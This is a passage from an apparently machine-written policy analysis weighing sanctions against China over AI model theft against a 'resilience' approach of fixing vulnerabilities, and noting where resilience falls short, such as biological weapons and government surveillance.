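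Beijing could retaliate against sanctions, a risk Just Security takes seriously. China could restrict exports of critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. After the October sanctions over Linwei Ding's theft from Google, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" (Associated Press, via ChinaTechNews.com, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex*, 2026). Sanctions also would not deter an intelligence service, because it does not depend on investors.

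People who put resilience first doubt that any set of controls will hold for long, as the Lawfare commentary on the "unwinnable battle" argued. CNAS takes a related position, arguing that officials should look at what Chinese systems can do, because how far they trail American ones matters less to a victim. It wants the government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release and to alert defenders to new dangers. This work costs little compared with chip enforcement and gives Beijing less reason to retaliate.

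Their best argument is that a repaired system is protected whichever route the attacker took. Nobody knows whether a state has already stolen a frontier model, but a hospital that has fixed a flaw is safe from that flaw either way. In the week of the three bills, the National Security Agency called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hashim and colleagues. Once a weakness is known, no control on weights or chips can undo that, and the only remedy is to replace the weak component.

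Resilience works less well where repair is slow or impossible, as it may be with biological weapons. It does not protect people whose own government uses AI to read their messages. Only a supplier's refusal to serve that government, or a shortage of chips, can hinder this surveillance, and neither affects a state that already has an open model and enough computers to run it.
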